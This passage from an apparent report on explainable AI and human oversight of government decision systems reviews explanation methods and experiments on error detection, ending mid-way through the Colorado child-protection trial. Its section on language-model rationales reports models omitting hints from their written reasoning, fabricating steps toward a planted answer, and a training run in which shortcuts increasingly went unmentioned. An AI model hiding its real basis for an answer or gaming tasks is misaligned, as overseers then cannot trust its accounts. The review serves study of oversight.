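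A counterfactual may also describe a claimant who couldn't exist, such as one with three fewer children but the same child benefit. The designer can rule out such cases, but only by listing which facts may vary and which must vary together. Like an attribution, a counterfactual describes how the model responds to a record, so it doesn't show that a claimant who moved back to the old address would be less likely to commit fraud.

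### Similar past cases

Showing officers similar past cases is appealing because they already reason from precedent. The software measures the distance between the new case and each old one, usually by comparing their inputs, and displays the nearest few with their outcomes. If eight of the ten most similar claims turned out honest, an officer might question a score of 0.55. Officers can also read the old files and notice a difference that the model has no data on.

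However, ten cases give only a rough estimate of risk. If each family had a 14% risk of foster care, the figure for a score of 15 in Colorado, a group of ten past families would include no placements about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). A screener who saw ten families with no placements might conclude that the score was far too high. A hundred cases would give a better estimate, but no screener could read that many files before each decision.

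Here too, someone has to choose how to define similarity, and the cases the software selects as most similar may not be the ones that shaped the model's score. The outcomes of those cases can also mislead, because an archive of investigated claims over-represents the kinds of people the agency's staff tended to investigate in the past.

Rotterdam used a model to select welfare recipients for re-examination. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer et al., 2026) reports that the model singled out people from vulnerable groups too often, probably because the training data came from cases that officials had chosen to examine. Showing an officer similar past cases from such an archive would repeat the bias, and the officer could mistake it for evidence.

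### Confidence estimates and abstention

A confidence estimate is an estimate of how likely the output is to be correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The model's builder can check calibration by comparing past outputs with outcomes, and correct the estimates if they are too high or too low. The agency can then set a confidence threshold below which the model abstains and an officer handles the case.

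This method may be the most practical of these for a busy officer because it helps pick out the cases most worth reviewing. But it gives the officer no reason to doubt any particular output and nothing to check against the file.

A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups. For example, it might produce 900 outputs, each with 80% confidence, and be right about 540 of 600 long-standing residents and 180 of 300 recent arrivals. That is 720 of 900, or 80%, so the confidence estimate passes the usual check. But the model is right about 90% of long-standing residents and only 60% of recent arrivals, so officers who relied on the 80% figure would scrutinise recent arrivals' cases too little.

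Low confidence can also have different causes. A Colorado score of 20, for example, corresponds to a 48% chance of placement. The training data might include thousands of similar families, with the outcome still so uncertain that no model could predict it much better. Or the family might be unlike any in the data, which makes the 48% itself unreliable. An officer can address the second problem by finding out more about the family, but a single percentage doesn't show which problem they have. Models can also give high confidence to cases unlike any in their training data, and a rule that abstains only when confidence is low will miss those cases.

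### Interpretable models, and what they cost

All the methods so far add something to a model the officer can't follow. The alternative is to use one whose own calculation can serve as the explanation. A scorecard gives a fixed number of points for each fact and adds them up, so a patient officer could redo the sum by hand. An additive model is more flexible and gives each input a curve:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

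One curve might show risk rising with each recent address change up to the third, then levelling off. The officer reads the height of each curve at the claimant's value. Explainable boosting machines, a popular kind, build these curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs.

The example claim needs such a term. The change of address adds 0.15, the mismatch adds 0.20, and having both adds another 0.10. An interpretable model would list that 0.10 separately, so the officer could see that the combination counted as suspicious and ask whether it should. The Shapley values split the 0.10 evenly between the two facts, so a reader couldn't tell that the combination had added anything.

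Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a post-hoc explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, the agency could use the explanation instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it doesn't know which. Rudin also held that on records with meaningful variables, a carefully built interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well. Garouani and Mothe take a similar position in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) and suggest hybrid models that could replace black boxes.

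The usual objection to interpretable models is that they lose accuracy on some tasks. Recent comparisons suggest that the loss is real but varies considerably. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tabular data that is designed to be interpretable. The network beat the other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, which suggests that simpler models lose some accuracy, but plain logistic regression did just as well on one dataset. XGBoost, a standard form of gradient boosting, was slightly ahead of the new network on three datasets and level with it on two.

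A hospital study, *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), also found that XGBoost predicted better than an interpretable score, but the score still substantially outperformed the checklist already in use. An agency whose officers currently select cases by hunch or tip-off might similarly gain most of the benefit without a black box.

The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a suitable formula, tended to perform best, and a dataset's features helped predict how the models would rank. There was no such dependable ranking for sorting cases into categories, so an agency that wants to flag fraud should probably try several models. The sparsest models also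 took much longer to train, but this affects the model builder, not the officer.

None of this shows how much accuracy an agency would lose by using an interpretable model for benefit claims or child-protection referrals. Some agencies have decided the loss is acceptable. Allegheny and Colorado use simple regressions, and Amsterdam built an interpretable model to screen welfare applications.

A slightly less accurate model can be worth using if its interpretability helps the officer catch more errors. Omar, the better of the two imaginary officers, cut a model's 100 errors to 85. Suppose an interpretable model makes 110 errors in the same 1,000 cases. If Omar's rates stay the same, about 89 errors remain, so the switch does harm. If seeing the calculation raises his hit rate from 60% to 70% with no more false alarms, about 78 remain. The switch breaks even at a hit rate of about 63%. We can't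 tell from Rudin's argument whether officers' hit rates rise that much, because this depends on how people use what they see, which only experiments can establish.

An officer may also be able to read a calculation without knowing whether it is fair or sound. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months without a break. Every officer could understand the rule, but it might still discriminate against women who had taken maternity leave. They add that thousands of simple rules can be too many for anyone to keep track of.

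Buszydlik and colleagues analysed what could have gone wrong in Rotterdam's whole system, including the work before and after the model's calculation, and found five types of hazard. In many cases, explanations could reasonably have addressed only a small fraction of the hazards, and several major ones would have remained even if the city had used an interpretable model. A readable set of weights might show an officer that being a single mother raised a score, but not whether the city had previously examined single mothers more often than other people. The officer would need to know that to judge whether the weight was justified.

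### Rationales written by a language model

A language model can justify its recommendation in ordinary sentences. For instance, it might justify refusing a claim on the ground that the claimant spent seven months abroad when the limit is six. Most officers would find this far easier to use than a row of numbers. But the justification is also an output of the model, which may have reached its recommendation in a different way.

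Researchers call a rationale faithful if it identifies everything that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how, even if it doesn't report every internal calculation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the facts in the prompt affect the answer through the written reasoning. If the facts bypass the written reasoning, it may look fine even though it didn't produce the answer.

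To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, experimenters usually add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". They find the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large number of these experiments. In one from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for a related model without special training in reasoning. The percentages depend on the test, and some researchers think that hint tests overstate the problem. But even at 59%, about two hints in five go unmentioned. In a case file, a colleague's note that the claimant "seemed evasive" could act as such a hint.

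In other experiments, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. In a trigonometry problem with the planted answer 4, a model worked backwards from 4 and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it. An officer reading that derivation would see a sequence of steps leading to 4, even though the model had started from 4.

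Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones could be better. There is also a serious argument that written reasoning is more trustworthy on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Barez and colleagues accept that the reasoning may then be part of the real computation, and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this view, but also a 2026 finding that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Much casework is probably fairly easy for a current model. A model can compare seven months with six without writing out any steps, so the explanation it gives may well have played no part in reaching the answer.

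Training can make a model's written reasoning leave out more of what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a good mark without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

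This was a small run and not part of any released product, so it doesn't show how often Gemini 4 Argon leaves things out, but it does show how a well-meant correction can backfire. If an agency marked down a drafting assistant whenever its rationale mentioned a claimant's nationality, the assistant might stop mentioning nationality but still rely on it just as much in its recommendations.

Officers may not see a model's full reasoning. Many systems reason at length and then show the user a shorter, more polished account. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work suggesting that the hidden reasoning may be more faithful than the visible answer, but an agency would normally show officers the visible answer.

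### Reading a fluent justification

An officer can still check an unfaithful rationale against the file, just as they can check a generated summary. If the claimant did spend seven months abroad, the limit is six months, and no exception applies, then the claim fails regardless of why the model recommended refusal.

Many decisions don't follow so neatly from a rule. Suppose a model recommends disbelieving an asylum applicant because two dates in the interview conflict. The officer confirms the conflict, but many truthful applicants mix up dates, so the officer still has to decide how much it matters. If the model actually based its recommendation on the applicant's nationality, the rationale would not reveal that, and an officer who gave the conflict extra weight because the model also noticed it would be counting a prejudice as a second opinion.

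*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a way to test such a rationale. The tester changes the facts the rationale presents as decisive and checks whether the model's answer changes as the rationale implies. In the asylum case, the tester could make the dates agree and run the assistant again. If it still recommends disbelief, the dates weren't decisive. The tester could also keep the original dates and change the nationality to see whether that affects the recommendation. Because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, the test needs many repetitions over many files, which makes it a job for the model builder or an auditor. Even then, passing the test for nationality wouldn't rule out an effect of religion or accent.

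Barez and colleagues defend this standard even though people also give reasons that aren't their real ones. They argue that in important matters others can question a person's account and compare it with documents, whereas people often accept a model's reasoning as it stands. They also point out that training can teach a model to leave the real basis for its answer out of its written reasoning, as happened by accident in Google's run.

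## Experiments on catching wrong recommendations, with and without explanations

Experimenters know which of a model's outputs are wrong, which agencies rarely do, so they can count how many wrong outputs people reject. Most of their results fit the theory fairly well. People catch few wrong outputs when they have nothing to check them against, and an explanation often makes people more likely to agree with the model whether it is right or wrong.

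The experiments measure four things that are easily confused. Trust is how much people say they trust a model, usually on a five-point scale. Agreement is how often their decisions match its outputs, and accuracy is how often their decisions are right. Error detection, or the hit rate, is the share of wrong outputs they reject. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every output scores 100% for agreement, 90% for accuracy and zero for error detection.

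### Laypeople with a risk score

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment with 554 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Some participants also saw the prediction of a model that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in American courts.

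Each estimate earned a mark of

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Answering 50% always earns 0.75. Participants who worked without the model averaged 0.756, which is barely better than that. Those who saw its predictions averaged 0.786, and the model alone averaged 0.807. So the score made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. The few who said they had copied it did best of all, and the few who said they had ignored it did worst.

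Green and Chen also tested whether people could tell how accurate the model was. Each participant saw a different set of defendants, and the model did well on some sets and badly on others. Participants' ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Those who were more confident in their own estimates did slightly worse.

People also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When it was higher than the estimates of unaided participants, it raised estimates for black defendants about 26% more strongly than for white defendants. Participants went above the model's figure in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, partly because they raised their predictions for previous arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants.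 This looks like selective adherence, although the experiment didn't measure what participants believed beforehand.

A second experiment, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), tested whether a different presentation would help. In it, 1,156 people each judged 40 defendants, and 732 people each judged 40 loan applicants. The table gives the average marks.

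| | Defendants | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score shown, and the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Green and Chen showed another group the score with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it. This group was no more accurate than people who saw only the score. With loans, people given the explanation relied more heavily on the better predictions, but with defendants they relied less heavily on them. Green and Chen ran ten tests of this kind, so one favourable result is weak evidence.

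The last row of the table is calculated rather than observed. It shows roughly the score a person would have earned by ignoring the profiles and answering 30% every time, since about 32% of the defendants broke the terms of their release and 26% of the borrowers defaulted. Only the people who made their own estimate first scored as well. A few facts about a stranger evidently do little to help a lay reader correct a prediction.

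Showing people how each case turned out made their estimates worse. After the first result, many moved their estimates towards 0% or 100%, presumably because every outcome they saw was either yes or no. An agency might cause the same problem if it sends officers the result of each case without wider statistics.

Better estimates need not produce better decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), 2,140 laypeople predicted outcomes and made decisions. Seeing the algorithm's risk score changed how heavily they weighed risk against other aims. In a government loan task, it made them more cautious, and that shift alone reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Checking only whether predictions were correct would not reveal this shift.

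### Explanations that persuade

Green and Chen's participants were much less accurate than the model, so they had few chances to improve on it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the model were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task.

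Everyone who had help saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, which is no real difference, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either.

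These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Both effects would follow if the explanation simply made people more willing to agree. In signal detection terms, their threshold for rejecting an output rose, and there is little sign that they got better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

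On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy on the model's mistakes by about five points. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed a few obvious errors learned to rely on the model less.

The human-written explanations did no better, which suggests that the quality of the explanations was not the problem. People still rated the human-written ones as more useful, which is a reason to be wary of evaluations that ask officers only whether they like an explanation.

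Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people evidence against the model's answer. When the model's confidence was low, the screen highlighted evidence for its second most likely answer as well as its first. People then agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but they were no more accurate overall. They still had to find the right answer themselves when they doubted the model's.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested explanations of risk scores, including counterfactual ones, and found that these also did not improve accuracy, fairness and reliability all at once. The maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues remain the main exception. They are consistent with the other results, because an explanation that traces a path through a hard maze gives people a quick way to check the answer. A highlighted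 word in a beer review shows why someone might call the review positive, but the reader still has to read the rest to check that judgment.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about it before they can accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

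In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. The table shows the results for the meals the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
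| Chose another wrong ingredient | 51% | 27% | 26% |

This measures error detection directly. People found the ingredient about half the time on their own, but less than a tenth of the time after seeing a wrong suggestion with an explanation. Cognitive forcing recovered a good part of the loss, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

The table also lists rejections and corrections of wrong suggestions separately. In the ordinary designs, people rejected 36% of the wrong suggestions, but chose the right ingredient in only about a fifth of those cases. With forcing, they rejected 52% and chose the right ingredient about half the time.

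Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, participants scored 57% with forcing, 56% with AI help but no forcing, and 42% with no AI help. Forcing must therefore have led them to follow fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether following a wrong suggestion does more harm than missing a correct one.

Participants who said they trusted the AI more, or would like to use it often, did worse when it was wrong. Forcing helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort, so an agency that imposes one procedure on a whole office may find that it helps some officers more than others.

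Green and Chen's participants who made their own estimate first also did slightly better than those who saw the score immediately, and they showed the least racial disparity. One reason was that their first estimates improved during the experiment, so they seem to have learned from the model. This may not carry over to professionals, since the doctors in the experiment mentioned earlier gained nothing from a compulsory independent assessment.

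### What the experiments show together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. There were losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

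The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered more. The combination tended to beat either alone where the people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. This is what the override condition implies if people can't tell which outputs are wrong.

The finding about explanations is unlikely to be specific to beer reviews, though an average over 106 experiments can't precisely predict results in a visa office. An agency may also have reasons to keep an officer who makes the results slightly less accurate.

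Green (2022) draws a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He finds that the vast majority of research on how people work with algorithms suggests they cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them. This seems about right for predictive outputs, at least when the person has no information that the model lacks. It is less convincing for checkable outputs, since few of these experiments let people look up the answer in a file.

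### Officials and other professionals

Officials have training, habits and a professional reputation, so they might behave quite differently from online workers. The experiments with officials mostly measure agreement and trust, so they provide limited evidence on whether officials catch wrong recommendations.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. They did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the three studies, so the experiments found no sign of automation bias in the sense of a special tendency to defer to machines.

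This doesn't show that people resisted bad advice, because they could have followed it equally often from the algorithm and the expert. To estimate how many wrong outputs its officers will accept, an agency needs to know how often people follow bad advice, and the comparison with a human adviser doesn't measure that.

The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. In the second study, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third study did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect this was because they ran that study soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly pursued many parents, often from minority groups, as fraudsters. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be less prone to this bias than the public,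 and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic imitation of a system that recommends where to send a patrol or what to do next. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and an explanation did not increase their trust.

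This could be selective adherence or sound practice. Human review is meant to let experienced officers reject recommendations that conflict with what they know about a situation. The experiment measured trust and agreement, so it doesn't show whether the rejected recommendations were worse than the accepted ones. It does suggest that officers who are confidently wrong will be hard to correct, even with a good model.

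In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had a system that discriminated, and others had one designed to be fair. The professionals were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their own preferences also affected whom they chose.

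This is unsurprising if each person sees one application at a time and can't compare it with similar ones. The experiment measured agreement, but because the experimenters knew which system discriminated, it also comes close to testing whether reviewers can detect errors, and they mostly failed to.

### Why two studies of fraud analysts disagree

In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) ran one of the few tests of explanations with professionals doing their normal work. Fraud analysts reviewed real card transactions with a model that was already in use. They first saw only the transaction data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter in addition to both.

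The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. These results suggest that the agency would do better to hide the model altogether, if it has the time. Comparing only the last two stages would show just the benefit of adding explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the real job and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. The main differences were the choice of transactions and the scoring of the analysts' decisions, which counted every transaction equally in the first study but took account of the money at stake in the second.

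Such a change can easily reverse a result. An analyst who catches nine frauds of £20 and misses one of £5,000 has a 90% hit rate but lets through nearly all the money. If an explanation helps mainly with small, obvious frauds, it will raise accuracy but hardly affect losses. The mix of cases matters for a similar reason, since an analyst who is very good at clear cases gains nothing from being tested on them.

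The second study is the better guide to whether a payments company should buy explanation software. A benefits agency would still have to run its own test, because the harm from wrongly stopping someone's income is not proportional to the amount of the claim. Neither study strongly supports using explanations, and their results differ on whether the effect is small or absent.

### Explaining bias

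An explanation could also show people that a model is unfair, without showing why it gave a particular output. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 American laypeople who decided whether to grant parole. The participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with both the advice and a chart of how biased the AI was.

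Accuracy was about 60% throughout. Agreement with the AI did not change significantly when the chart appeared, going from 59% to 57%. But participants' accuracy then differed less between black and white candidates, and between male and female candidates. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

This conclusion has a problem. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and a chart, and the study measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction. Even an unbiased person will do better on one group than the other by luck, and the gap will be larger when they make fewer decisions. The table compares the observed gaps with those luck alone would produce in people who are right 60% of the time for both groups.

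| | Alone (8 decisions) | With advice (16) | With advice and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy gap between black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

From the arithmetic, the unequal numbers of decisions appear to distort at least this measure, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that they would not distort the results. Using equal numbers would be an easy way to resolve the question.

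The experiment could not have shown much about catching errors, because the AI's advice was right exactly half the time and a random number generator produced the bias charts. Neither gave participants any real help, so it is hard to know what good reviewing would have involved, other than perhaps ignoring both.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes and then surveyed 223 people about a system for finding illegal rentals. Respondents thought better of a decision-maker that included a human than of a fully automated one, although they had no evidence that the human would catch mistakes. An agency could therefore gain public confidence by adding a reviewer even if that reviewer catches no mistakes.

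### Reviewing as a job

Experiments usually tell participants exactly what to do with each output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants more freedom. They asked 12 people with experience of marking student work to oversee an AI that had graded 82 answers, and allowed them 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon realised they couldn't finish, and found the work frustrating. One complained of having to read and assess everything and then compare the marks as well. Some felt useless or bored, and one felt bad about looking only for marks to deduct.

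After discussion, participants came up with better plans. One was to check answers with extreme marks, such as zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. Another was to look for students whom a harsh mark would push below the pass line. Participants who designed their own screens wanted ways to sort and group the answers, and some left out the button for accepting each mark because it tempted them to grade everything again.

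The workshops studied people's experience, and Faas and colleagues did not count how many wrong marks participants caught. Some of the ideas could make detection worse. For example, checking only answers with full marks will never help a student whom the AI failed by mistake. But the workshops do show how even experts can misunderstand the job. When they were told to oversee a system, they redid its work. That is the most natural way to review an output, but it is also the one an agency with a backlog has the least time for.

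### Language models as reviewers

Some organisations would like another model to do the first review. In *Beyond accuracy*, five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations. The average share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account of the assistant's checks to 60% with a detailed one.

The most common reason the models gave for rejecting good recommendations was that the customer reviews they were shown did not say which restaurant they were about. When the experimenters labelled each review with its restaurant, the models stopped giving this reason and false alarms fell sharply, but some remained. Three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the account grew longer, often because no review confirmed that a requirement had been met. For the other two, both made by Anthropic, the rate of false alarms barely changed.

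One model's reported confidence averaged 94% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence gave no useful warning of these errors. A rule that sent only its uncertain verdicts to an officer would have missed nearly all of the wrong rejections.

If half the recommendations are wrong, a detailed account is worthwhile only when a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If fewer were wrong, the ratio would have to be even higher, because there would be more correct recommendations to reject by mistake.

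These results are not evidence about officers, who might skim a long account and accept it, as most of the human experiments suggest. The labels offer a more promising lesson. Any reviewer would find it hard to check a summary containing "a neighbour reported shouting" if it didn't specify which household the neighbour meant.

### What the laboratory leaves out

In Buçinca's experiment, a mistake only meant a little more rice on an imaginary plate, and the best performer in each batch earned a $3 bonus. Nobody in these studies had to explain to a supervisor why they closed a case that went wrong. Real consequences might make people more careful, or might make them follow the model so they can blame it for mistakes. We can't tell which from online experiments with small bonuses.

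Most of the lay experiments lasted less than half an hour, though the parole experiment took about an hour. That is too short to learn much about boredom or the carelessness that can follow months of correct outputs, and too short for people to discover a model's weak spots, as an officer who uses the same tool for years might. Boredom and carelessness could make officers worse than the participants at catching wrong recommendations, while experience could make them better, so the laboratory results could be either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

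The need for a known answer also limits which cases experimenters can use. Green and Chen had to leave out defendants whom the courts had kept in jail, since nobody knows what they would have done if released. Bansal and colleagues chose reviews with a clear meaning. Both choices are sensible, but officers spend much of the day on cases where the facts are disputed and the outcome may never be known.

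Experimenters also choose how often the model is wrong, usually setting a high rate so that there are enough errors to study. The simulated AI in the meal experiment was wrong 25% of the time, Bansal's review classifiers 16% and the parole adviser 50%. Whether review looks worthwhile can depend on this rate. Ruth, the imaginary officer who rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, would leave the number of errors unchanged at the meal experiment's rate. With the parole adviser, she would cut 500 errors in 1,000 cases to 300. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, she would more than double the number of errors.

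The most serious omission from these experiments is probably the officer's own knowledge, which most of them excluded by design. Participants who judged defendants saw the same facts as the model, plus race and sex. They couldn't call a school or remember that a child's father was in jail. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can't find errors by looking harder at the model's inputs, but rather weak evidence about whether a call screener who knows the family could find them.

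An experiment can combine random assignment with real cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), earlier studies of how risk scores affect judges relied on court records or hypothetical cases. The paper describes a field experiment in which a judge received the scores for a random selection of real defendants.

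## Trials and records of officials at work

Grimon and Mills also chose at random which real cases came with a risk score, but they studied about 170 officers instead of one judge and tracked what later happened to the children. Their trial is the best evidence so far that officers can make better decisions with a score whose calculation they can't see. The best field evidence on whether officers can tell a wrong score from a right one comes instead from a software fault.

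### The Colorado trial

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports to the child-protection hotline. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five officers each reviewed the latest reports. One officer looked up the family's records while another typed notes, and the team then had to decide unanimously whether to send an investigator. The teams sent one for about 30% of reports.

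The trial randomly assigned families to two groups, and teams could see the scores for only one of them. For the other group, the tool showed nothing and teams worked as usual. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. Officers did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the family's highest score most prominently. A chart in the corner showed the chance of foster care at each score, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score itself. Officers knew what the model predicted and what information it used, which was mostly the family's past contact with child protection. They could look up nearly all of this information themselves. They also knew that the model did not use the new allegation, and their training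 included examples of why that mattered. If a caller clearly describes sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation even if the family has no history and a low score. A family with a long history may score high even when the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, a strength because hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency investigated the family. Children whose scores were available to the team later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than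 those who didn't.

All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the decreases was significant on its own. The share of children with the worst index values fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that test. They had chosen the six outcomes beforehand but not the way to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, some a little weaker. For 11% of the children in the score group, the score was temporarily unavailable when officers tried to open it, and these children fared about as well as those in the comparison group. These results suggest a real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

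### How a score can help without anyone following it

The teams carried out about the same number of investigations, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated. The chance of an investigation hardly depended on the score in either group.

The teams instead chose better among children with similar scores. Children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than equivalent children in the comparison group, although the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The investigators didn't normally see the score, so the increase probably reflects the teams' choices of whom to investigate.

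There are some clues to how this happened in the teams' notes. When the score was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were concentrated in difficult reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that officers with the score had less work to do piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to how the new allegation fitted into it. This is plausible, but they can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to think about history.

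These officers used the score as one fact about the family rather than accepting or rejecting it, and the tool's output never included a recommended decision. The theory of hits and false alarms therefore doesn't describe what they did very well.

The effects on different groups are harder to judge. In the comparison group, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had worse hospital outcomes than other children, and Black children probably did too. The tool appeared to shrink these gaps by 50 to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. When officials did not see the score, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores, but the rates were comparable when officials saw it. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in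 some of the groups in this comparison, so the true change could be much smaller.

### Would the model have done better alone?

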